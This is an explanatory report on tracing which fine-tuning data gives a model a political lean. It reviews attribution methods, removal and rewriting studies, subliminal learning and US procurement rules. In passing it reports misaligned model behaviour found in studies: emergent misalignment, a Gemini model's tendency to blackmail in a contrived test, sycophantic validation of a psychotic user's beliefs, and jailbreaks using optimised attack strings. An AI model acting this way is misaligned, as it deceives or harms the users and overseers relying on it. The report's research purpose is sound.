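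A harder test of prediction gave weaker results. *where do llm values come from* ranked 265 values, such as luxury or respect for intellectual property, by how strongly a model's answers favoured them, and tried to predict from the training data how the ranking would change. It compared activations, gradients and a text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. Most predictions beat chance, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rose or fell together depending on how often the model refused requests, so a method that detected only a change in refusals could appear to predict changes in dozens of values.

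According to the same study, a positive average projection doesn't mean that a value will become stronger, because the direction for that value can contain a general component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore compared values only with one another. The company could instead project a neutral dataset in the same format and check whether supplier B's answers score higher. The predictions also barely changed when the researchers used only 1% of each dataset. A trait spread that evenly is easier to describe with averages than with a list of top examples.

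### Asking a judge

The judge method needs no access to the company's model. A language model reads each example and rates it according to written instructions. Xiao and Aranguri had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in a pair from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected one's. For politics, the company could ask for a rating from −5 for strongly left-wing to 5 for strongly right-wing. At the price Xiao and Aranguri paid, 50,000 ratings would cost about $33.

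A language-model judge can follow an argument and detect when an answer quotes a view in order to reject it. People can read its stated reasons and check a sample of its ratings by hand. But it rates the text, not the effect of training on it, so an example gets the same rating whichever model the company fine-tunes. A balanced answer would get about 0, even if training on it moves a left-leaning model to the right. The rating also depends on the instructions. A judge instructed to look for political claims will not flag the country-music answers, while one instructed to look for any hint of a conservative identity may flag thousands of harmless examples.

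### Look-alikes

The benchmark *DATE-LM* compared attribution methods with judges and other simple alternatives. One of its tests hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one. The first three methods used Llama-3.1-8B, and the last two are language models trained specifically to recognise unsafe text.

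| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

In *DATE-LM*, representation similarity, which compares activations directly without building a direction, was nearly perfect at finding unsafe training examples until the data included refusals of toxic requests. A refusal shares most of its content with a toxic answer, and the attribution methods flagged many refusals as unsafe. The performance of the two specialised judges barely changed. The political equivalent is a slanted question with an even-handed reply, which may produce activations similar to those of a right-wing example. Directions built from matched answers to the same questions should help tell the two apart, though *DATE-LM* didn't test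 them.

No ready-made judge for political slant has the same advantage. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that moderation classifiers are limited to the categories their developers defined. Some also perform poorly within those categories. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool scored only about 0.25 in both versions of the test.

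Simple methods also did well at choosing training data for a particular skill. Data chosen by a weighted form of representation similarity led to 62.4% correct answers on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 60.2% for random choice and 58.4% for gradient similarity, which took nearly twice the computation. Attribution had a clearer advantage over keyword search in tracing facts, after the researchers replaced names in the training data so that matching words no longer revealed the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, gradient similarity placed 62.6% of the relevant examples in its top 50, against 31.3% for keyword search. Representation similarity placed 62.5% there, so even here gradients added almost nothing.

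### Causes that do not look political

Projections, activation differences and judges all rely on a model to find examples that resemble the trait. If the examples that caused the shift don't look political, these methods can miss them and still return a plausible list of political examples. The mistaken mathematics solutions are an example of this failure for "evil". The same failure could occur for politics with the dry economics answers and the musical tastes that shifted GPT-4.1, or with the coding problems that brought out a liberal lean in OLMo 3.

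Activations have some advantage over a judge because a model can associate text with politics even when a reader would see nothing political in it. In *where do llm values come from*, training on buggy code weakened some safety-related values. Activations predicted this change moderately well, but a text-embedding model, which represented the data only as harmless programming questions, couldn't predict it. Similarly, an answer recommending country music might project to the right on a political direction because the model associates the music with conservative people, even though the answer says nothing political.

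The company can check whether its direction picks up such associations before it relies on the scores. It can pair answers to the same music questions, one preferring country and the other pop, and see whether the country answers consistently project further right. If they don't, a low score is no reason to rule out supplier B's finance advice.

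## Removing the flagged examples and retraining

Every attribution method produces a ranked list of examples, which can look convincing and still be wrong. In a removal test, the company deletes the highest-scored examples, retrains from the same starting model with the same settings, and measures the lean again. If those examples caused part of the rightward shift, the new model should lean less to the right than one retrained after deleting the same number of random examples.

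### Running a fair test

Each random run should delete a different set of examples, so that the baseline doesn't depend on one unusual set. The company also needs to train each version with several seeds, because detecting a shift of 0.02 took 36 runs per version with the noise assumed earlier. Training all three versions (full data, flagged examples deleted and random examples deleted) would therefore take 108 runs, or four and a half days at an hour each.

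The company should first try the method on data where the cause of the political lean is known, such as Graham and colleagues' mixture of left-leaning economics answers and generic ones. Otherwise, a failed test would mean little, because the method might not work on any data.

The retrained model must also still work as an assistant. A model that rambles or ignores the question expresses few political views, so a judge would probably score it near the middle. If deleting the flagged examples damaged the model in this way, the deletion would appear to have removed its political leaning.

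In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled removal test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and scored each example with EK-FAC. They deleted the highest-scored fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 seeds. They also tried deleting the lowest-scored fifth, which should have the opposite effect. For comparison, they ranked the examples by harmfulness, as rated by the specialised judge WildGuard.

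| Fifth of the examples deleted | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores were informative at both ends of the ranking, but deleting the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by only five points. Repeating some of the remaining examples, to keep the amount of training the same, made almost no difference.

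Paulo and colleagues also tried a mixture of half bad and half good advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC, yet deleting examples by EK-FAC's scores changed the model's behaviour at least as much as deleting them by WildGuard's. The share of bad examples that a method finds therefore only imperfectly predicts the effect of deletion.

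The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3–0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. OLMo's own scores were usually a better guide to what to delete from its data than scores from other models. If the company can, it should compute the scores on the model it fine-tuned.

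### A case with a known cause

Rosser and Lee's July 2026 study is the closest to the company's problem, because they tried to delete the training examples that caused a liberal lean. They first checked their methods on the mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method selected 6,000 examples to delete, and they retrained the model on the remaining 6,000.

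| How they chose the 6,000 | Share that were risky answers | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | none | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| From the known labels | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge almost matched the known labels, and the probe and the activation method clearly beat random deletion. EK-FAC took the most computing time but beat random deletion by only 1.8 points. Each rate comes from about 800 replies, so sampling error alone could account for that difference.

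EK-FAC also removed more of the risky answers than the activation method (4,249 compared with 4,058), but the resulting model was about twice as misaligned. That fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter much more than others.

This test was easy for a judge because risky financial advice is recognisable when you read it. It shows that the methods can work, but not that they would identify a dry economics answer as the source of a political shift.

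### The liberal lean

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B as it stood after mid-training. Fine-tuning it on all the official data would have taken too much computation, so they used LoRA and a 1% sample, about 25,000 examples, with the same balance of subjects as the whole. They looked for habits that the official fine-tuned model had and the starting model seemed to lack, and settled on seven:

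- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers in line with the Chinese government's positions
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- telling people that their feelings are valid
- using bold type and other formatting
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The researchers wrote 100 questions for each habit and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Then they scored all 25,000 training examples for each habit with the same four kinds of method, deleted the top 10%, and retrained the model. In a second round, they deleted the top 25%.

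Deleting the flagged examples generally did no better than deleting random ones for the liberal lean and most of the other habits. Deleting flagged examples at the 10% level barely changed any habit except refusal.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is the hardest to explain. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contain "feeling". Deleting 10% of the data should have been enough to remove them all, but the retrained model still validated feelings as much as before.

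Perhaps removing 10% or 25% wasn't enough. Rosser and Lee tested this for one habit, presenting both sides, by deleting more and more of the examples that the judge had flagged. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they deleted examples at random.

After retraining without the examples that the probe had flagged for ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks much less. But it also scored like the starting model on every other habit, so the retraining had mostly failed to turn it into an assistant. Without the scores for the other habits, this deletion would have looked like a success for the probe.

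The judge's prompt may have been poorly suited to the political case. It instructed the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences, which seems right for a lean that appears after training on code. But the influences it listed were mostly compliance, deference and hedging, and the researchers changed only the description of the habit from one test to the next. To find the source of a liberal lean, the judge would also need to consider what an answer assumes about topics such as welfare or policing. With a better prompt it might have found more, though that wouldn't explain why the probe, the activation method and EK-FAC also failed.

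Changing the examples instead of deleting them didn't help either. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This surprising result may not hold up. In a quick replication with Claude, a commenter found that removing bold from the right part of the data did help. But the commenter couldn't reproduce the original starting point. Rosser and Lee's model used bold in 29% of its answers before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards, while the commenter's already used it in 69% before fine-tuning, perhaps because the questions were different. The commenter warned that the replication could also contain subtle errors.

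The small scale of the main experiment limits the findings more generally. A judge rated only 49% of the new model's replies as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the official model and 14.5% for the starting model. Full fine-tuning on all the data might teach some of these habits in a way that removing the flagged examples could undo. So the study is good evidence that removal can fail to change a political leaning, but it doesn't establish that it always will.

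### Why refusal was different

Deletion clearly reduced only one habit, refusal, and the probe and the judge worked best. Refusal was also the only habit that didn't increase at all when Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone. When they then added the quarter of the data that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse.

Removing the flagged examples and retraining shows whether a model needs them to acquire a habit. Adding them to neutral data is a useful follow-up that shows whether they are enough to produce the habit. The company could add its flagged tax answers to a set of coding answers and check whether the model shifts to the political right.

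*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that deletion can also make models harder to trick into harmful answers. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the top 20%, fine-tuned three small models with three seeds each, and attacked them by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

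| Model | All the data | After deletion by a judge | After deletion by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Deleting 20% at random also did worse than deleting by gradients. The models mostly kept their abilities in mathematics, coding and medicine. Many of the deleted examples looked harmless, such as answers in which a program had crashed and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive, because they didn't delete each kind separately to see which mattered.

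One encouraging result is that a gradient method found examples that a judge missed. The method also worked across models, since all the scores came from a single Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Paulo and colleagues found that scores transferred less well, but they were ranking examples that were all bad in much the same way. Models may agree more on broad differences between examples than on fine ones.

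Success with safety behavior may not carry over to political leanings. Harmful requests resemble one another, and a dataset usually contains examples written specifically to teach a model to refuse them. Goodfire's experiment on preference data, another success with safety, removed many pairs that rewarded harmful replies without reducing scores for mathematics or following instructions. A political leaning that nobody meant to teach may not come from any comparable set of examples.

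### Already there, or spread through the data

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their failures. Fine-tuning may bring out habits that the starting model already had as part of an assistant character. Alternatively, fine-tuning may teach the habits, but with each example contributing so little that no small group matters. The company would want to know which explanation is correct, because it could fix the second problem by buying different data.

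An ordinary removal test can't distinguish these two cases. Suppose 25,000 examples move a model's lean by 10 points, and a perfect method ranks them. In the first row below, 500 examples cause the whole shift, each contributing equally. In the second, all 25,000 contribute equally. In the third, any 250 examples are enough to bring out the full lean.

| Cause of the shift | Top 10% deleted | Random 10% deleted | Random 1% kept |
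|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in 500 examples | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Spread over all the examples | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Elicited by any 250 examples | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Deleting the top 10% identifies the concentrated cause. The other two rows differ by only one point in that test, and seed noise could easily hide that difference. They differ greatly when the company keeps only a random 1% of the data, but it would have to repeat those 250 examples to give the model enough training to act as an assistant.

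Real cases can fall in between. Paulo and colleagues found that training OLMo on a random 5% of the bad advice made it slightly more misaligned than training it on all of the advice, which looks like elicitation. But the choice of examples also mattered, since one selected 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another gave only 20%.

For the liberal lean, most of the evidence favours elicitation. The lean appeared after training on coding problems alone, and after training on only reasoning and science problems. The starting model's results also generally moved closer to the fine-tuned model's when Rosser and Lee began its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only the replies that a judge accepted as usable. But beginning with "Okay" did not increase refusal. A sizeable gap remained only for bold type, refusal and validating feelings. Much of the apparent political shift may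 therefore have come from comparing a model that answers questions with one that often strays off topic.

In another test, they cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a habit appeared, then let both that model and the starting model continue. The starting model mostly continued in the same way, except for refusing and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. Deleting the flagged examples affected refusal but not the validation of feelings, so even a habit learned in fine-tuning can be hard to remove.

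OLMo's earlier training makes elicitation plausible. Its mid-training covered 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning, including Tulu 3, from which the developers later drew some of the fine-tuning data. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning set does little if the model has already learned from it, or from something very similar.

To get around this, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the work on the model as it was before mid-training. That earlier model needed four times as much fine-tuning to behave like an assistant. Compared with the full data, narrow data now produced less of the assistant-like behaviour, as one would expect if mid-training had built the assistant character. Deletion also worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But they tried deletion on only two habits, neither of which was the liberal lean.

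The coding result doesn't rule out the other explanation, because language models wrote the answers to the coding problems, and the answers may contain patterns from those models that are unrelated to code. To test this, someone could train on answers to the same problems from a model with different politics and see whether the lean changes.

The company may not need to settle this. If it subtracts the shift of a control model trained on neutral data, as suggested earlier, any lean that almost all assistant data elicits will mostly cancel out. In Rosser and Lee's case, that would probably have left little to trace. The company should start deleting examples only if a clear difference remains.

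### What 1% of a dataset can predict

The study of OLMo's values, *where do llm values come from*, adds some evidence that the causes are spread out. An earlier version on preference tuning, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels), reported a correlation of 0.741 between the changes in values predicted from the data and the actual changes. The later study's predictions barely changed with only 1% of the data, and it concluded that the values were probably spread through the data.

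That conclusion goes a little further than the result supports. A 1% sample also estimates an average well when a modest minority of examples causes the whole effect. If 2,500 of the company's 50,000 examples caused the slant, a random 500 would contain about 25 of them, the same proportion as in the full set. The result makes it unlikely that a few dozen examples are responsible, but data from one supplier, making up 5% of the set, could still cause all of the slant.

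The same researchers did change a model's values by deleting data, but they had to delete half of it. Fine-tuning OLMo on only the safer half of a set of conversations made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole set. Deleting a large share of the data by score may therefore work even where deleting 10% has no visible effect.

They also describe a case in which a ranking explained little. After preference tuning, OLMo had begun to validate the beliefs of a user with psychosis. In the top-ranked training pair, the preferred response went along with a request and the rejected one refused it. In the bottom-ranked pair, the refusal was preferred. The ranking doesn't show why pairs like the first prevailed over pairs like the second, even though the first seems to explain the change. As the researchers point out, some example will always rank first, whatever the cause. If the company's top example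 is an essay against taxes, that alone isn't evidence that such essays caused the shift.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* found the same problem in the company's own models and tried replacing answers. It studied traits such as date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from OLMo's data. Both traits persisted when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but they largely disappeared when the answers were OLMo's original ones, which other models had written.

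The researchers then selected the 734 questions where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these questions with OLMo's removed the date confusion, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Deleting the same questions had almost no effect. The pattern was similar for blackmail and 540 questions that involved role-play. Apparently, when the most obvious examples were deleted, the model learned the trait from the milder ones that remained, whereas replacement answers taught it to answer those questions differently.

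The researchers also mixed the two sets of answers at random in different proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, as it would if the cause were spread through the data. A small share of Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce blackmail. The researchers argue that deletion works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but badly when any large enough part of the data can produce the behaviour.

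The company could try this with supplier B by keeping B's questions about policing, having a different writer answer them, and retraining. If the shift remains after deleting the examples but disappears after replacing the answers, the company has a remedy. It still has to be careful about calling B's answers the cause.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They wanted to change how often models decline to answer unanswerable questions. For four models with one to seven billion weights, they used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They then changed the same examples in different ways: deleting them, doubling their weight in training, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers, either to decline or to attempt an answer.

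Rewriting the answers in the flagged examples moved all four models in the intended direction, and further than rewriting the same number of random examples. Deleting or doubling the flagged examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, although these methods should have worked best because influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841. The selected examples are those that EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

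| Change to 2.5% of the data | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly taught refusal made the model slightly less safe. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones. Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deletion, but they removed at least four times as large a share of the data. As a side effect, rewriting the answers as refusals lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

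These results separate an example's causal effect from its leverage. An example has a causal effect if the model would have behaved differently without it, and leverage if a different answer to the same question would change the model a lot. Supplier B's policing answers could be balanced and have no effect on the lean, yet rewriting them as left-wing arguments would move the model to the left. In that case, the company would be wrong to tell B that its answers had caused the lean.

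Leverage is still useful to a company that only wants to fix its next model. To also learn something about cause, the company could rewrite the flagged left-wing answers to be neutral, and do the same to an equal number of random answers. Even then, the neutral answers are new training data with their own effect. Balanced economics answers, for example, moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

### Traits that no reader can see

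In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a preference for some animal and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that isn't just numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than it did before fine-tuning. The effect is most reliable when both models start from the same weights.

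A judge can't find anything in such data, but attribution might, because it measures the data's effect on the model rather than the meaning of the text. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested this on three models with three animals each, training every student with ten seeds. EK-FAC worked well on Qwen2.5-3B with a preference for dogs. The 30% of sequences with the highest scores passed on the preference as strongly as the full set, and students trained on only the lowest-scored sequences named dogs less often than the original model did. The separation between high-scored and low-scored sequences was much weaker for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole sequences was almost useless for every animal except dogs.

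Scoring individual tokens worked better. The preference seems to depend on a small share of tokens scattered over many sequences, so averaging scores over a whole sequence dilutes the signal. But the results varied between models and animals, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation. They concluded that attribution can't reliably filter out subliminal learning.

Another approach gives up on finding the examples and tries to describe what the whole dataset teaches. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, introduced a method called SALVE, which looks for an instruction that would make an ordinary model write data like this. It works in three steps:

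1. Keep the model's weights fixed and learn a set of numbers to put in place of its written instructions, choosing those that make the training data most probable.
2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions in words.
3. Build up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. One result on the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE also recovered the preference from datasets that had failed to change the student, so a hidden trait can be present in the data without affecting the model trained on it. It also worked on preference pairs that the researchers had selected to make a model more sycophantic, though the pairs showed no obvious sign of sycophancy.

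According to Hu and colleagues, the traits that models can pass on in this hidden way include attitudes towards political figures. Data with no visible reference to a politician can therefore shift a model's sentiment towards that politician.

The company could run SALVE on each supplier's data separately and look for a political instruction in the results. But a single short text can express only the most prominent thing a dataset teaches, which for ordinary instruction data may be a tidy, helpful tone. The recovered text can also contain inventions, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one of the sycophancy prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data that researchers had built to carry a hidden trait. Even if SALVE produced a sentence about low taxes, the company would still have to retrain without that supplier's data to find out whether the data had shifted the model's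 political leanings.

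## Attribution in audits of supplied data and models

A removal test requires the training data, the starting model and the means to retrain it. Most people who want to know why a model leans right have none of these. The developer of the base model holds the pretraining data. Suppliers A, B and C write the fine-tuning answers, and each sees only its own. The company fine-tunes the model on all three suppliers' answers. A deployer, perhaps a bank or a government agency, then offers the model to users. The deployer is often the first to notice a political leaning, but it may have access only to the model's answers.

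### What each level of access allows

| Access | Methods that can run | Question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Survey questions, graded by a judge model | Does the model lean, and on which issues? |
| Weights | Contrastive targets and concept directions as well | How strongly does it favour one side, and how far has it moved from a public base model? |
| Weights and data | Judges, projections, gradient comparisons, influence functions and retraining with guessed settings | Which examples might be responsible, and does this data tend to produce the shift? |
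| Weights, data, checkpoints and recipe | TracIn, f-INE, MAGIC if the run can be replayed exactly, and retraining with the original settings | Which data shifted this particular model? |

An auditor with the weights but not the training data can still compute gradient scores, but those scores don't show what the company trained on. If the auditor has the data but not the training settings, they have to guess the learning rate and the number of passes, then check that the political shift reappears.

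The levels of access aren't strictly ranked. Graham and colleagues never had GPT-4.1's weights, but they had their own data and OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could compare models trained on different answers. That kind of access is more useful for deciding whether supplier B's data matters than having the weights without the data.

Access can also differ between stages of training. The company may have complete records of its own fine-tuning but know nothing about the base model's pretraining.

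### A case of full access

Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the OLMo models, describes how outside researchers used everything in the last row of the table. Ai2 publishes its preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and a standard set of evaluations. Goodfire's researchers used them to trace a known problem: preference tuning had improved OLMo's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

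The researchers traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied. They then altered the data and measured whether this reduced the problem and preserved the improvements. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says they "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" because they could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints.

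The work also uncovered a change that few people would think to test for. Preference tuning had made OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. A political shift could be just as narrow, such as a change only in how the model discusses one country's police budget, and a general questionnaire would miss it.

Ai2 has an interest in showing that openness is useful, and its account omits how much of the problem the researchers traced. Full access also doesn't guarantee an answer. Rosser and Lee had OLMo's public data and weights but failed to remove its liberal lean.

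### Choosing a method after seeing the results

An auditor who has the weights and the data can run a dozen attribution methods, and they will give different lists of training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* measured how much 12 methods differ. They fall into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

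One of their tests measures how well one method's scores predict which of two training examples another method rates as more influential. Guessing would be right half the time. On average across models and tasks, the predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only pairings of shared-word methods with text-embedding methods exceeded 65%.

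Even methods from the same family can disagree on data like the company's. For two gradient methods, one adjusted for the optimiser and the other for curvature, each method's selections predicted the other's only 56% of the time on a broad instruction dataset. The figure was 11 to 20 percentage points higher on the other four tasks.

Some of the disagreement arose because keyword search often matched examples on a shared prompt template. If supplier B starts every question with the same phrase, its answers could move up the list together for that reason alone. The study also cautions against using a method from one family to pre-filter examples for a method from another. It had no political target and no retraining, so the company can't use it to decide which list to believe.

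The researchers warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit this disagreement, and a rough calculation shows how easily. Suppose the scores are unrelated to the real cause, and each analysis picks one of the three suppliers at random as the main cause. With four methods, the chance that at least one picks B is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. If the analyst also tries three targets, such as taxes, policing and immigration, there are twelve analyses and the chance is 99%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but an analyst who wanted to blame B would rarely need to try many. An honest analyst could also go wrong by trying methods until the top examples looked sensible.

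The company should therefore settle its plan before anyone sees a score. The plan should name the survey questions, the control data, the scoring method and its settings, the number of seeds, and the effect size that would count against a supplier. Giving each supplier a dated copy would make later changes visible. The company can still run other methods as long as it reports all the results.

### Auditing the three suppliers

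To check the shift itself, the company first fine-tunes the starting model on its full data and, separately, on the same amount of neutral data in the same format. With the seed noise assumed earlier, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 36 runs on each dataset. If the two sets of models lean right by the same amount, the audit can stop.

If a difference remains, the company scores all 50,000 examples with the method it named in advance. A method that needs less compute is enough, because the company uses the scores only to decide what to test. For example, it might decide to test B's finance answers in a separate retraining run.

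The main evidence comes from retraining the model with each supplier's data removed in turn. The company also removes suppliers two at a time, since two may have sold similar answers. All versions should train for the same number of steps, or the models with less data might shift less simply because they trained less. For the supplier with the largest effect, the company trains one more version with the same number of examples removed at random.

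That makes nine versions, so at 36 runs each the audit takes 324 runs, or thirteen and a half days on one machine at an hour per run. Making the tests strict enough for six supplier comparisons would raise the total to about 500 runs. With only ten runs per version, the audit would take less than four days but could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.04 or more.

These invented results use the scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

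| Training data | Average lean | Drop from full data | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.12 | | |
| Neutral control | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.076 to 0.104 |
| Without A | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.024 |
| Without B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| Without C | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.014 to 0.014 |
| Without A and B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.076 to 0.104 |
| Without A and C | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.024 |
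| Without B and C | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| As many examples as B supplied, deleted at random | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.024 |

Removing B's data lowers the lean by 0.05, which is 0.04 more than random deletion does. Removing A's data alone has no clear effect. But without B's data, the model still leans 0.04 further right than the control, and that difference disappears only when A's data is also removed. A company that replaced B and kept A would therefore correct only part of the lean.

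For C, an effect larger than about 0.014 in either direction is unlikely, but C may still have had a smaller one. The intervals cover only the variation between seeds. A different set of survey questions could give different averages, so the company should recalculate the results on random resamples of its questions. The model already in use came from a single run, so its lean could easily differ from these averages by 0.05.

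No one should read B's answers one by one before this point, because one memorable essay against taxes might influence which questions and groups the company chooses to test. Reading the answers can suggest how they shifted the model, perhaps through a house style or a habit of citing the same think tanks. The company can test each idea by rewriting or removing those answers and retraining. It still can't measure the effect of a single answer, because that would take far too many training runs.

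### What a commercial product promises

Some companies sell attribution as a ready-made feature. Seekr's documentation page *Training data attribution* describes one that takes a response from a fine-tuned model and returns the question-and-answer pairs that influenced it most. The feature rates each pair's influence as high, medium or low, where high means that the example "strongly shaped the model response". Seekr recommends the feature for finding the cause of wrong answers, for improving datasets, and for audits and compliance.

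The documentation gives no accuracy figures, reports no removal tests and doesn't explain how Seekr calculates the levels. A buyer therefore can't tell whether "high" refers to an effect on the model or to a resemblance between two texts. The feature explains only one response at a time. It leaves out examples it rates as irrelevant, so an auditor can't compare the flagged examples with the rest.

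Each result includes a file identifier that leads back to the source document. This would be useful in any audit because the company could connect an example to the supplier and delivery it came from. But the attribution feature works only on deployed models that customers fine-tuned on Seekr's platform after 22 September 2025. Before relying on it, the company could plant a set of slanted answers, check that they shift the model, and see whether the feature finds them.

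### What US buyers must ask for

In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the Office of Management and Budget, quotes both principles and explains how agencies should apply them.

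The word "intentionally" limits what attribution could contribute. A removal test might show that B's answers moved the model to the right, but not that anyone intended them to.

Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more can ask about training activities and request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask it to disclose any changes it made, including fine-tuning. None of these requests covers training examples, and the memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as weights where possible. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has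 since set out the same principles in an acquisition letter.

In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for much of the federal government, asked for comments on a later draft of a clause for language-model contracts. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the draft listed training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways ideological content might get into a model. Contractors would have had to "ensure" that their models followed the principles, which would have given them a strong reason to examine their suppliers' data.

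The final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, is weaker. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to train and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The government can test the model for bias and unsolicited ideological content. If a material change to the model materially increases bias in its outputs, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. To detect such an increase, the company would have to measure its model's political lean before and after fine-tuning, but it wouldn't have to find the cause.

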